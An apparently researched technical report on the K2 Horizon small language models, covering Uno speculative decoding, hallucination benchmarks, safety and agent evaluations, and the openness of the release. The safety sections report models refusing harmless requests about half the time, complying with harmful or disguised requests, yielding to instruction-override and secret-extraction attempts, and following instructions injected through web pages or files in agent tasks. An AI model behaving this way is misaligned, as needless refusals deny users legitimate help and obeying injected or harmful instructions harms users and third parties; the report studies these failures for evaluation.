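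Speculative decoding gets around this by drafting the next few tokens with a method that needs little compute, then having the main model check them all in a single pass. The draft usually comes from a separate, smaller model, but Uno uses the main model for both drafting and checking.

### Drafting a block in one pass

For drafting, Uno adds a low-rank adapter (LoRA) to each attention and feed-forward matrix:

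W = W_base + (α/r) × U × D

W_base is the original matrix, and U and D are two thin matrices. The rank r, here 128, is the number of columns in U and rows in D. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its adapter has 1.05 million. Altogether, the adapters add about 0.35 billion weights to the 7B model and 0.11 billion to the 0.9B model.

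To draft a block of B tokens, the software adds B − 1 random tokens after the existing text and runs the model once. At the last real token, the model uses only its original weights, so the first drafted token comes from the same probability distribution as in ordinary decoding. At the random tokens, it also uses the adapters, which are trained to predict the real text that belongs there. The idea comes from diffusion models, which usually take many steps to turn random noise into text, whereas Uno takes one.

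The model drafts all the tokens at once, so it can't choose each one based on the others. After "She flew to", both "New York" and "Los Angeles" may be likely, and the draft could come out as "New Angeles". The second pass is there to catch such mistakes.

### Checking the draft

In the second pass, the base model processes the drafted block without the adapters and assigns each drafted token a probability p. The software compares p with q, the token's probability during drafting. Both passes use the same KV cache, because the original weights computed all the keys and values for the existing text.

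The software accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, giving each token a probability proportional to max(p − q, 0).

Suppose only two tokens can follow "New":

| | "York" | "Jersey" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in drafting, q | 80% | 20% |
| Probability in the base model, p | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of acceptance if drafted | 75% | 100% |
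| Drafted and accepted | 60% | 20% |
| Drawn as a replacement | 0% | 20% |
| Final probability | 60% | 40% |

The draft contains "York" too often, so the software rejects it a quarter of the times it appears and replaces it with "Jersey", the only token that appears too rarely in the draft. The final probabilities then equal the base model's.

The same holds for any number of tokens. The chance of drafting and accepting a token is q × min(1, p/q), which equals the smaller of p and q. Replacements add max(p − q, 0), and the two amounts sum to p. A poor draft therefore slows generation but does not change the distribution of the output.

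Sahoo and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without Uno on 12 benchmarks. The model averaged 76.4% with Uno and 76.6% without it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

### How many tokens a pass can produce

Each round takes two passes, one to draft and one to check. The first drafted token always passes the check. If the second fails, its replacement still counts, so the round produces two tokens. If all B tokens pass, the check also supplies the probabilities for one more token, which makes B + 1. Dividing by the two passes gives

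1 ≤ tokens per pass ≤ (B + 1)/2

With a block of four, the limit is 2.5 tokens per pass. Longer blocks raise the limit, but later tokens are harder to guess. On seven benchmarks, the 7B model averaged 1.8 tokens per pass with blocks of four, 2.2 with blocks of eight and 2.3 with blocks of 16.

The best setting for a busy server is a single draft of four tokens. With one user, the processor has enough spare capacity to check many alternatives at once, so the software considers the 32 most likely tokens at each position in a block of 16 and keeps the 32 most likely sequences, which form a tree. On a busy server, this second setting limits the 7B to 2,665 tokens per second in total, a quarter less than ordinary decoding.

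The tree also needs a different acceptance rule. The min(1, p/q) rule is exact only if the software draws the draft at random with probability q, but the tree contains the most likely tokens instead. An exact alternative is to draw each token from the base model's probabilities and continue down the tree as long as a branch contains that token. Sahoo and colleagues write out their algorithm only for a single draft, so anyone who relies on the exact guarantee for one user should check the tree code.

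### Training the adapters

The K2 Team froze the base models and trained only the adapters, using 7 billion tokens from the fine-tuning data, about 0.03% of the number used to pre-train the 7B. The team started with blocks of two tokens and moved to four and then eight. For the 7B, this took about 60 hours on 64 H200 processors, or 3,840 processor-hours. The team gives no time for the 0.9B.

Training compares two sets of predictions for the same text. The base model receives the real text, while the model with adapters receives random tokens in place of the current block. The main part of the loss is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of |p − q| over all tokens. In the "New York" example, this distance is 20%, equal to the chance of a rejection. Reducing it therefore increases the number of accepted tokens.

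Sahoo and colleagues give conflicting values for the adapter's strength, α/r. Their main text gives α as 256, which makes the ratio 2, but an appendix gives the ratio as 64. Anyone repeating the training should check the value in the released files.

The adapters still work after moderate changes to the base model. In one experiment, Sahoo and colleagues trained them on a fine-tuned model and then applied reinforcement learning to the base weights alone. The average fell only from 2.25 to 2.10 tokens per pass. The existing adapters would therefore probably also speed up the later 7B checkpoint, which loops less, and the check would preserve that checkpoint's output. Uno also sped up the reinforcement learning itself by as much as 40%, mainly in maths and coding.

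### Measured speeds

The following speeds come from the K2 Team for the 0.9B and from Sahoo and colleagues for the 7B:

| | 0.9B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **One request** | | |
| Ordinary decoding, tokens/s | 576 | 176 |
| Uno, tokens/s | 681 | 383 |
| Speed-up | 1.2× | 2.2× |
| Tokens per pass with Uno | 1.73 | 2.7 |
| **64 requests at once** | | |
| Ordinary decoding, tokens/s in total | 9,643 | 3,577 |
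| Uno, tokens/s in total | 11,848 | 5,255 |
| Speed-up | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Tokens per pass with Uno | 1.50 | 1.9 |

To get these timings, the researchers first measured the average number of tokens per pass on benchmarks. They then timed the generation of 8,192 tokens after 1,024 random ones, with the software set to accept that average on each pass. This keeps the text length equal for every method, but the timings don't come from real tasks, and a particular task may run faster or slower.

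The gain on a given task is hard to predict. The K2 Team reports 4.2 tokens per pass for the 7B on GPQA Diamond, while IFM's model card for the adapter gives 2.71. But their averages over all benchmarks are nearly identical, at 2.7 and 2.71.

### Why the 0.9B gains less

The K2 Team does not explain the gap, but its figures help narrow down the causes. The speed-up equals the number of tokens per Uno pass divided by the time that pass takes relative to an ordinary one. For a single request, this relative time is about 1.46 for the 0.9B model and about 1.2 for the 7B.

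Lower acceptance reduces the 0.9B's speed-up more than the extra time per pass does. If the 0.9B produced 2.7 tokens per pass, as the 7B does, it would run about 1.8 times as fast as without Uno. If Uno instead added only the same proportion of time to each pass as it does for the 7B, the 0.9B would run about 1.4 times as fast.

The extra time probably comes from work that does not shrink in proportion to the model, such as building the tree and starting many small calculations. An ordinary pass takes 1.7 milliseconds in the 0.9B and 5.7 in the 7B. Uno adds about 0.8 milliseconds in the 0.9B and 1.0 to 1.4 in the 7B. The adapters are also relatively larger in the 0.9B, at 13% of the backbone compared with 5% in the 7B.

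With 64 requests, a Uno pass takes 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as an ordinary pass in both models, so nearly all of the remaining gap between them comes from how many drafted tokens pass the check. If every drafted token after the first had the same chance of passing, that chance would be roughly three quarters for the 7B and just over half for the 0.9B.

The reason for the lower acceptance is less clear. The more likely cause is that a small model has less capacity to predict several tokens ahead. Another possibility is that the adapters learned from fine-tuning data that the 0.9B never trained on, so its own writing may differ from that text. This is less likely because Qwen3-8B reached about three tokens per pass for a single user with adapters that Sahoo and colleagues trained on unrelated public data. Training the 0.9B's adapters on its own output would help separate the two explanations.

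*Accepted Prefixes Are Not All You Need* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports a negative result for a similar design, in which an adapter on the main model also drafts the tokens. Drafting this way takes a full pass through the model, so generation may not get much faster even when many drafted tokens are accepted.

### The launch claim of threefold speed

At launch, MBZUAI said that the technique speeds up models "by roughly 3X", without naming a model, a processor or a number of requests. No published measurement supports that figure. The 7B's speedup reaches 2.2 times, or 2.3 times if calculated from the slightly higher speed of 405 tokens per second on IFM's model card. Sahoo and colleagues also mention a speedup of up to three times in their abstract, but their best measured result is 2.5 times, for Qwen3-8B with a single request.

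The claim may come from the 7B's 2.7 tokens per pass, which rounds to three. The model would be that much faster only if a Uno pass took no longer than an ordinary one.

The claim also cannot apply to all three small models, because the K2 Team lists no adapter for the 3.7B model. The method should work for that model, though, and the code is public.

### Other drafting methods

EAGLE-3 and DFlash also draft tokens for a main model to check. EAGLE-3 uses a small added network that drafts one token after another. DFlash uses a separate diffusion model that drafts a whole block at once, and LMSYS's *The next generation of speculative decoding* (2026) describes its use in SGLang, a program for serving models. Sahoo and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen3-8B:

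| | Ordinary decoding | Uno | DFlash | EAGLE-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added parameters | – | 0.35B | 1.05B | 0.40B |
| One request, tokens/s | 176 | 445 | 370 | 284 |
| 64 requests, tokens/s in total | 3,662 | 5,733 | 5,351 | 4,944 |

Uno also needs about 8 GiB less memory at 64 requests, because the other two keep a second KV cache for drafting. But its lead over DFlash on a busy server is only 7%, and Uno's own developers ran the test. They trained its adapters on reasoning text and tested all three methods with reasoning switched on. DFlash's developers recommend switching reasoning off for more speed. Doing so nearly doubled the tokens DFlash produced per round but lowered Qwen's average score from 76% to 55%. The comparison is therefore most relevant to models that reason at length, as K2 Horizon's do.

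The K2 Team also compares the 7B with three models that generate text by diffusion:

| | K2 Horizon 7B with Uno | DiffusionGemma | Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 14B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, tokens/s | 405 | 836 | 290 | 769 |
| Highest total, tokens/s | 5,255 | 1,136 | 2,794 | 1,197 |
| SWE-bench Verified, % | 72.4 | 18.7 | 0.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | 44.6 | 14.7 | 4.5 | 27 |
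| GPQA Diamond, % | 75.6 | 70.7 | 40.4 | 77 |

vLLM's *DiffusionGemma* (2026) describes DiffusionGemma, which has 26 billion parameters, as built on Gemma 4. The model is about twice as fast as the 7B for one user, but the 7B is far better at agentic work. Nvidia's 14B is closest to Uno in design, since *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) describes a mode in which one network drafts tokens and checks them, with an optional adapter for drafting. The 14B scored low partly because the test limited its answers to 8,192 tokens, while the 7B could write 131,072.

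Mercury 2's developer, Inception Labs, offers it only as an online service. The total that Sahoo and colleagues cite for it was measured with ten requests at once, compared with 64 for the 7B, so it is not a true maximum.

### Phones and laptops

No one has published measurements of Uno's speed on a phone or laptop. The K2 Team offers the adapters only in BF16, with no GGUF version for llama.cpp and no MLX version for Apple chips. Sahoo and colleagues support Uno in SGLang and Nano-vLLM, which are mainly useful on servers and workstations.

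Generating text with Uno requires software that loads the adapter, switches it on at the right positions and checks the draft, according to s-sahoo's *uno-qwen3-8B*. Support for ordinary LoRA files is not enough. hermitdave's *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno MLX 4-bit*, a community version for Apple chips, instead merges the adapter permanently into the weights. It produces one token at a time, so it loses Uno's speed-up, and the altered weights may also give worse answers than the ordinary 7B.

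With suitable software, the 0.9B could gain more on a phone than on an H200. Reading its weights takes about 9 milliseconds on a current iPhone, so a fixed overhead of a millisecond would matter less. But a phone has far less spare arithmetic capacity for checking 32 sequences at once, and rejected tokens waste battery power. At 16 bits, the adapters would also take 0.7 GB of memory for the 7B and 0.2 GB for the 0.9B. Compressing the base model might lower the acceptance rate, because the adapters were trained to match the uncompressed weights.

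DFlash is further along on Apple chips, where *DFlash-MLX-Universal* by tritesh provides a community version for MLX. To use it with K2 Horizon, someone would first have to train a matching draft model.

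## Factual reliability and safety at small sizes

The small K2 Horizon models recall few specialist facts, and as agents they often carry out harmful instructions. Both problems matter more on a phone or laptop than in an online service. A company that hosts a model can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, block accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once. A downloaded model may run offline, with none of these protections unless the app's developer adds them.

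Owners can also change the weights. PollardWeights, for example, offers a heavily compressed copy of the 7B, and further training can weaken a model's refusals. IFM has published checkpoints from before post-training, which may refuse less than the finished models. The K2 Team's tests of compressed weights did not measure refusal, so the effect of compression on safety is unclear.

Someone with bad intentions would probably get more help from a larger open-weight model. A small model is more likely to harm its owner, who may trust a wrong answer or give an agent too much access to files.

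### Accuracy and hallucination

The main evidence on factual recall comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 short-answer questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions are meant to be so difficult that only an expert would know the answer. One asks which 2020 Privy Council case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The model gets no tools or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident.

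A second model grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two scores follow from the counts:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy measures how much a model can recall, and the hallucination rate measures how often it gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. The K2 Team reports "non-hallucination", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. A model that never answered would score 0% on accuracy and 100% on non-hallucination.

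IFM reports 14.3% accuracy for the 7B model on its launch card for the Uno add-on. The table compares the model's scores, in per cent, with those of other K2 Horizon models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the two published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Non-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 0.9B | 7.2 | – | – |
| K2 Horizon 3.7B | – | – | – |
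| K2 Horizon 7B | 14.3 | – | – |
| K2 Horizon 32B | 18.2 | 24.8 | 69.7 |
| K2 Horizon 36B-A4B | 18.8 | 25.0 | 69.2 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 23.0 | 19.5 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7 | 53.9 | 9.1 |

The K2 Team describes the AA-Omniscience test settings for the 3.7B but doesn't report its score. The team tested the 7B on only the 600 public questions, and it got about 86 right. Those questions are probably a fair sample, because public and private scores differ by only 0.2 points on average in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of the test. The highest accuracy on the revised test is 68%, from Claude Fable 5.1.

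GPT-5.6 Luna recalls more than twice as many facts as the 32B, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers because it rarely declines to answer. The small models' missing non-hallucination scores therefore matter as much as their accuracy. At the 32B's hallucination rate, the 7B would give almost two wrong answers for every right one, and at Luna's rate it would give more than five. The 0.9B would give about four even at the 32B's rate.

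The 375B's training suggests that the 7B and 3.7B may have non-hallucination scores closer to the 32B's than to Luna's. The 375B scored 15.1% before reinforcement learning, 34.9% after merging and 74.7% in the finished model, while its accuracy stayed between 23% and 25%. The 32B and 36B-A4B reached about 70% without any reinforcement learning, so the final fine-tuning probably taught the models to decline to answer. The 7B and 3.7B had a similar fine-tuning stage, but the 0.9B did not, so there is less reason to expect a similar score from it.

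How readily a model declines to answer also depends on how training rewards declining. In the 375B model's reinforcement learning, a right answer to an answerable question earned 1 point, declining earned 0.25 and a wrong answer earned nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than declining whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis' overall index subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining, so guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above 50%.

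Post-training can also make false answers harder to remove. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that once training has reinforced a model's own false answer, later checkpoints recall it about as often. The models also became less likely to choose "None of the above" when it was correct. The harm was greatest with the hardest questions, which could affect small models more because more questions are hard for them. The 7B and 3.7B may have avoided much of this, since their reinforcement learning covered maths and coding.

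A small model can have a low hallucination rate. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed two rivals of the small K2 Horizon models, MiniCPM5-1B at 1% with reasoning switched off, the lowest rate listed, and G9v3-3B at 12%. The 1% rate means that MiniCPM5-1B almost never answers wrongly on this test, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model can answer.

### What search can repair

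Search can supply facts that a model never learned, including anything newer than its training data. It does not help if the model does not search when it needs to, or searches for the wrong thing. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a question to search efficiently. They consider models with low accuracy but few hallucinations good candidates for tool use, because such models can pass on the questions they can't answer. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which has a hallucination rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, close to the 7B's.

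An app can avoid part of the problem by searching before every answer, so that the model only has to read the results. This should suit the 7B, which scored 68.0% on AA-LCR's questions about long documents, but it is riskier with the 0.9B, which scored 18.0%. Without an internet connection, either model can search only what is stored on the device.

Search also takes memory. By the end of its training, the 375B's search expert used about 62,000 tokens per task, about 84% of them from text returned by tools. A task of that length would need 8.5 GiB of cache on the 7B.

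### How the models respond to harmful requests

The K2 Team tested all six models on 88 English safety tasks from 65 datasets, using up to 200 prompts from each task, for a total of 16,458 per model. Five of the tasks used multi-turn conversations. The prompts included open and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models had no tools, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, graded their final answers but not the reasoning before them.

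The models refuse openly harmful requests less reliably as they get smaller, but the decline is gradual. The average score on the 23 tasks that test this falls from 0.976 for the 375B to 0.873 for the 0.9B, though this means the failure rate rises more than fivefold, from 2.4% to 12.7%. Models down to the 7B resist disguised requests about as well as the 375B.

The 3.7B and 0.9B models are worse than the 7B at recognising physical hazards, resisting pressure to agree with the user, and giving reliable facts. These abilities decline more than refusal does. The team charts the declines but gives no exact scores in the text.

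A likely reason is that these tasks require more knowledge. An openly harmful request often contains words that signal harm, while a question about mixing two household cleaners may sound routine. Recognizing the danger requires knowing that the chemicals react. Correcting a user's false claim also requires knowing the relevant facts.

Each model answered each prompt once, and nobody adapted the prompts to its answers. The K2 Team acknowledges that this probably makes the scores optimistic. On a local device, a user can retry as often as they like. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failure, the 0.9B would comply with about a third of openly harmful requests within three attempts, and the 375B with 7%. The real figures are probably lower because the models fail on some prompts much more often than on others.

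### Weaknesses at every size

Some problems are about equally common in all six models. The most noticeable to ordinary users is refusal of harmless requests. On two sets of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, the models answer only about half (0.475 and 0.505). The 375B does better across all ten excessive-refusal tasks, averaging 0.800 compared with 0.637 for K2-V2.

The other shared weaknesses are:

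- **Conflicting instructions.** The scores are 0.705 and 0.735 on tests in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions or extract a secret from them.
- **Role-play and similar disguises.** Two tests of this kind give 0.705 and 0.740.
- **Help with cyberattacks.** The score is 0.760, the lowest for any kind of openly harmful request.

The K2 Team concludes that the training recipe, rather than model size, causes these weaknesses, so one change could improve the whole family. But post-training differed between the models, so any common cause is probably in the data or training stages that all six share.

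The amount of safety data may partly explain these results. About 1% of the 16.6 million examples that the team accepted from public datasets for later training came from the two safety datasets. The team does not report whether more safety data would help, and adding only examples of refusals could make the excessive refusals worse.

### The small models as agents

The K2 Team also ran all six models through 311 agent tasks, 254 malicious and 57 harmless. Each model worked in OpenCode with the same browser, files and commands, and had one attempt at each task in an isolated environment. For most tasks, GPT-4o read the full record and rated the agent's harmful help from 0 to 3. A rating of 0 or 1 means the agent gave no usable help.

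These are the shares of directly malicious requests that ended with such a rating, in per cent, where higher is safer:

| Kind of task | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B | 375B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malicious code | 37.5 | 100 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Harmful use of tools | 60.0 | 80–85 | 80–85 | 80–85 |
| Browser tasks from SafeArena | 90.0 | 40.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Tasks from DecodingTrust | – | 72.7 | 45.5 | – |
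| Running malicious code | 0.0 | 30.8 or less | 30.8 or less | 23.1 |
| Malicious changes to files | Under 50 | Under 50 | Under 50 | 50.0 |

The 3.7B and 7B models handle harmful requests well when the harm is described in words, such as a request for malicious code, but badly when the harm lies in an action, such as running existing code. The 375B has the same problem, so using a larger K2 Horizon model would not solve it.

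Small differences in the table mean little because they reflect only a few tasks. The percentages are consistent with eight tasks for writing malicious code and 13 for running it, which add up to the 21 direct coding requests. The 3.7B model's lead over the 7B on DecodingTrust is probably three tasks out of 11.

The 0.9B's 90% on browser tasks also doesn't prove that it is cautious, because a model that can't operate a website can't do much harm there. Safety scores can be misleading for this reason. Over all malicious tasks, the 32B looks as safe as the 375B (59.1% and 58.3%), but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 86.0% for the 375B. The team's account doesn't include harmless-task completion rates for the three small models, so it is hard to tell how much of their apparent safety comes from failure.

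The most serious risk for a local agent is indirect prompt injection. The user asks for something harmless, but a web page, file or tool result contains instructions from someone else, and the agent follows them. In 40 such tasks, the 375B model fully refused once and gave usable help towards the harmful goal 25 times. The team's breakdown by size covers only direct requests, so it does not show how the small models compare on these tasks.

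The K2 Team attributes the failures to "shallow safety", meaning that the models react to the words in an attack rather than to what an action would do. This could also explain the excessive refusals, since a harmless question can contain alarming words. *K2-V2* reports the same sensitivity to wording, based on a manual inspection of that model's refusals.

IFM's download pages for the 7B and 0.9B models have the same ready-made commands for connecting them to several local agents, including OpenClaw. The OpenClaw command contains an option called "accept-risk". Neither page lists any safety results.

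### Limits on deployment

The K2 Team considers the 375B, 32B and 36B-A4B viable for chat if developers test them for the intended use and add external safeguards. The 3.7B and 0.9B would also need to be limited to tasks that don't involve physical safety, factual questions or situations where agreeing with the user could do harm, which excludes much of what people ask a general assistant. In its conclusion, the team does not place the 7B in either group. The 7B resists disguised requests about as well as the 375B, but its low factual accuracy is a reason to check its answers too.

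Agents built on models of any of these sizes should have restricted access to files and code execution, and a person should approve any action with serious consequences. The K2 Team names prompt injection as the first weakness to address, and finds no support for leaving the models unattended or giving them broad authority.

These limits affect the 3.7B and 7B most, because agentic work is their main strength. A coding agent that asks before each risky command can still save time, but someone has to be present to answer. Developers who want it to work alone would have to confine it to an isolated copy of a project, without passwords or personal files, and review the changes before using them. The team's tests also leave out some risks, including deception, persuasion, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

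## What researchers can inspect and reproduce

K2 Horizon's release includes far more than an ordinary open-weight release, but not enough for researchers to repeat the training exactly. The published material is most complete for pre-training and least complete for mid-training and post-training, where the 3.7B and 7B models learned most of their agentic skills.

### What "fully open" means

Anyone can run, examine and modify an open-weight model, but its weights do not show what it was trained on. The K2 Team follows the stricter LLM360 definition of openness. *LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) called on developers to release all training code and data, along with checkpoints and intermediate results.

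The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, asks for less. Version 1.0 of its definition for AI requires the weights, the complete code and information about the data. That information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Whether the developer must share the data itself depends on its legal status, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*:

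| Kind of training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone may inspect it while it stays online | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable from others, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as private medical records | Describe it in detail |

The organisation allows these exceptions because the law sometimes permits training on data but not sharing it. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) welcomes the definition but calls its rules on data sharing contentious. The Open Source Initiative does not certify models, though LLM360's first two models, Amber and CrystalCoder, passed when volunteers tested the definition.

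The 3.7B and 7B models seem to come close to this standard for pre-training, because the K2 Team names the outside datasets it used and says which parts it kept. The case for the 0.9B model is weaker because its data mix isn't published. None of the three fully meets the original LLM360 definition, since some of the data is missing.

### What is available

The K2 Team's November list includes 380 checkpoints for the whole family, 174 of them for the small models:

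| | 0.9B | 3.7B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the final weights | 2.2 GB | 10 GB | 18 GB |
| Checkpoint tags | 36 | 68 | 70 |
| Approximate storage for all checkpoints | 80 GB | 0.7 TB | 1.3 TB |
| Training runs with public logs | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Average gap in pre-training, at least | 140 billion tokens | 320 billion tokens | 310 billion tokens |

Each checkpoint has a tag on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the models, and users can load a checkpoint by giving its tag as the revision. According to IFM's model card for the 7B, "base_final" and tags of the form "mid_*_final" mark the ends of training stages.

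The last row divides all of pre-training by the number of tags, which understates the real average because some of the tags belong to later stages. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and usually kept one every 5,000 steps for evaluation, but it published far fewer. The published checkpoints are good for following slow changes, such as the growth of factual knowledge, but are too far apart to show what happens inside the model during a loss spike that lasts a few steps.

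LLM360 documented the training of an earlier model, K2 Diamond, in finer detail. The model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, released 140 checkpoints, about one for every 10 billion tokens, and the exact sequence of training data between them. The K2 Team's list for K2 Horizon does not include such a sequence. For K2 Diamond, Liu, Tan and colleagues also kept training for a few steps after two large loss spikes and published the damaged checkpoints for others to study.

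It does include five datasets, which total 21.6 TB:

| Dataset | Contents | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360-v2 | Web text and questions about it | 5.29 TB | CC BY 4.0 |
| Math-Reasoning | Solutions, rewritten solutions and dialogues | 4.46 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| Code-Reasoning | Programming tasks and solutions | 3.28 TB | Apache 2.0 |
| SFT-Reasoning | Instructions and conversations | 0.16 TB | Apache 2.0 |
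| Pretrain-Behaviors | Texts based on retrieved documents | 8.37 TB | Apache 2.0 |

Downloading all five at one gigabit per second would take about two days. CC BY 4.0 permits reuse, including commercial use, as long as the user gives credit. A licence on a collection does not necessarily cover the copyright in each document. Liu, Tan and colleagues state that the licence on K2 Diamond's data covers the curated dataset but not the underlying contents.

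The code is in 17 repositories. They include xLLM for training, RL360 for reinforcement learning, Eval360 for running benchmarks, and the programs that produced the synthetic data. The logs record the loss and benchmark scores at regular intervals, so researchers can do some studies without running a model.

### What is missing

At launch, IFM's pages were inconsistent about what was public. The 7B's card described the checkpoints, data and code as released, while the 375B's card listed them as coming later. The day after the launch, the dataset links that Cornelißen tried returned an access-restricted error. IFM had released only a preliminary version of the 32B, which matters for comparisons with the 7B. According to IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, the final checkpoint would come later.

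By November, the K2 Team listed public links for all six final models, their checkpoints and the pre-training datasets. Three large gaps remain.

The first is data from other organisations. The team prepared about 9.4 trillion tokens from public collections, including Nvidia's Nemotron sets and the source-code collection RefineCode, but does not redistribute them. Researchers have to get the collections from their publishers, who may change or withdraw them.

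The team also withholds its multilingual data, about 1.9 trillion tokens before mixing. Source code and multilingual text together make up about a fifth of the final mix for the 3.7B and 7B models, so the 21.6 TB lacks at least that share of their training tokens. Anyone studying how the models learned Arabic would have to reassemble much of the relevant text.

The most important gap is the mid-training and post-training data, which contains 106 million documents and agent records totaling 1.17 trillion tokens. The K2 Team offers only the pipelines for regenerating it. The pipelines need large teacher models, and the team also made about five million requests to a web search service. If a teacher model had to regenerate half the tokens, a server generating 10,000 tokens a second would need almost two years. The result would also differ from the original, because teacher models choose tokens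 partly at random and the web changes.

This limits what outsiders can learn about the SWE-bench scores, because they can't search the actual pull-request data for the 500 benchmark tasks. They can still run the public filtering code on GitHub's archived records to see which of those tasks pass the filter, and the models probably trained on the ones that do.

The list of artefacts also does not include optimizer states, the running averages that the optimizer keeps for every weight. A run cannot resume exactly without them, but researchers can still continue from a checkpoint if they raise the learning rate gradually. The K2 Team did this when it changed the 375B's data mix, discarding the old optimizer state and raising the learning rate over 1,000 steps.

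### Whether the weights match the data

Publishing weights and data together does not prove that the weights were trained on that data. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that training twice on the same data gives different weights on current systems, and that few organisations could afford a second run. Users therefore still have to trust the developer's account of what the model was trained on.

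Researchers could partly check IFM's training log by continuing training from a published checkpoint for 1,000 steps and comparing the loss with the logged values. For the 3.7B model, this would take about two and a half days on one server with eight H200 processors. Without the missing data and optimizer state, the curves would match only roughly, but a large difference would be worth investigating.

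Zingg and colleagues also note that a fully open model can depend on teacher models that are not fully open. The K2 Team generated most of its own synthetic text with GPT-OSS and Qwen3, whose training data is not public. Researchers can trace a behavior of the 7B model to a document that GPT-OSS generated, but they cannot inspect the training data that led GPT-OSS to generate it.

### Two pairs trained on identical batches

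The order of the data offers the most unusual opportunity for research. Four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, the 3.7B and 36B-A4B in one order and the 7B and 32B in another. Both models in each pair received the same batch at every pre-training step.

| | 3.7B | 36B-A4B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data order | First | First | Second | Second |
| Backbone parameters | 3.8 billion | 36.2 billion | 6.9 billion | 32.2 billion |
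| Backbone parameters used per token | 3.8 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.9 billion | 32.2 billion |
| Layers | 36 | 48 | 36 | 64 |
| Width | 2,560 | 2,560 | 4,096 | 5,120 |
| Normalization groups | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 |

The 7B and 32B models allow a fairly clean test of the effect of size. Both are dense, use the same kind of normalization, and set the learning rate by the same rule. They were also trained on the same data, so training data cannot explain why the 32B answers a question that the 7B cannot.

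Researchers can compare the 3.7B with the 36B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, to study what a model gains from holding many parameters while using only a fraction of them for each token. The two models have the same width, attention heads and learning rate, and do similar amounts of computation per token. But the 36B-A4B also has more layers and two new attention components, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mixture of experts.

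Both comparisons work best on checkpoints from the end of pre-training, because the models' post-training differed. Each model also has only one training run. A second run of the 7B with different random starting weights might differ from the first by as much as some of the effects under study.

### A worked example: the cause of loss spikes

The 7B model had 403 loss spikes in the training that led to its final version, and the 32B had 100. A researcher with only the public logs and a laptop could use the shared batches to test whether particular passages of text cause spikes.

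The first step is to find the spikes in both logs with the K2 Team's own measure:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, or 11,000 steps. MAD is the median distance of those losses from m, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A spike starts when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

The second step is to count how often both models have a spike that starts within five steps of the other's. If the spikes were independent and spread evenly, the expected number of matches would be

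403 × 100 × 11 / 1,100,000 ≈ 0.4

because there are 11 possible starting steps in each window. Three or more matches would then occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Real spikes come in clusters, so a better estimate of chance comes from shifting one log by a random number of steps, counting again and repeating this many times.

The 7B and 3.7B serve as a control. They trained on the same corpus in different orders, so their spikes should match only by chance, or about 0.9 times by the same formula. If the 7B and 32B had many matches and the control pair had few, that would suggest the text causes the spikes. If neither pair had more matches than expected by chance, the cause would more likely be the state of each model, such as unusually large weights.

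One incident in the 375B's training suggests that both can matter. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The team repeatedly restarted from a checkpoint shortly before the spike, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. When the team restarted from more than 3,000 steps earlier, the model passed the same point without trouble. If every attempt used the same batches, the text in them was not enough on its own to cause the spike.

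### Loss curves that nearly coincide

The four models that share the 22 trillion tokens also have nearly the same loss curve once the K2 Team adjusts for their different final losses. It divides each model's loss by that model's median loss over the last 1% of steps:

normalized loss = loss / median final loss

It then plots this against the share of the run completed after warm-up. The division makes every curve end near 1, but it does not force the earlier parts to match. They still match across dense and mixture-of-experts models, even for the 7B, which had 43 rollbacks.

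If a new model follows the same curve, its developers can predict its final loss early. Suppose the earlier models' loss was 1.06 times its final value after 30% of the run. A new model with a loss of 1.06 at that point should finish at about 1.00. A run that moves away from the curve may have a fault worth fixing before it wastes more computation.

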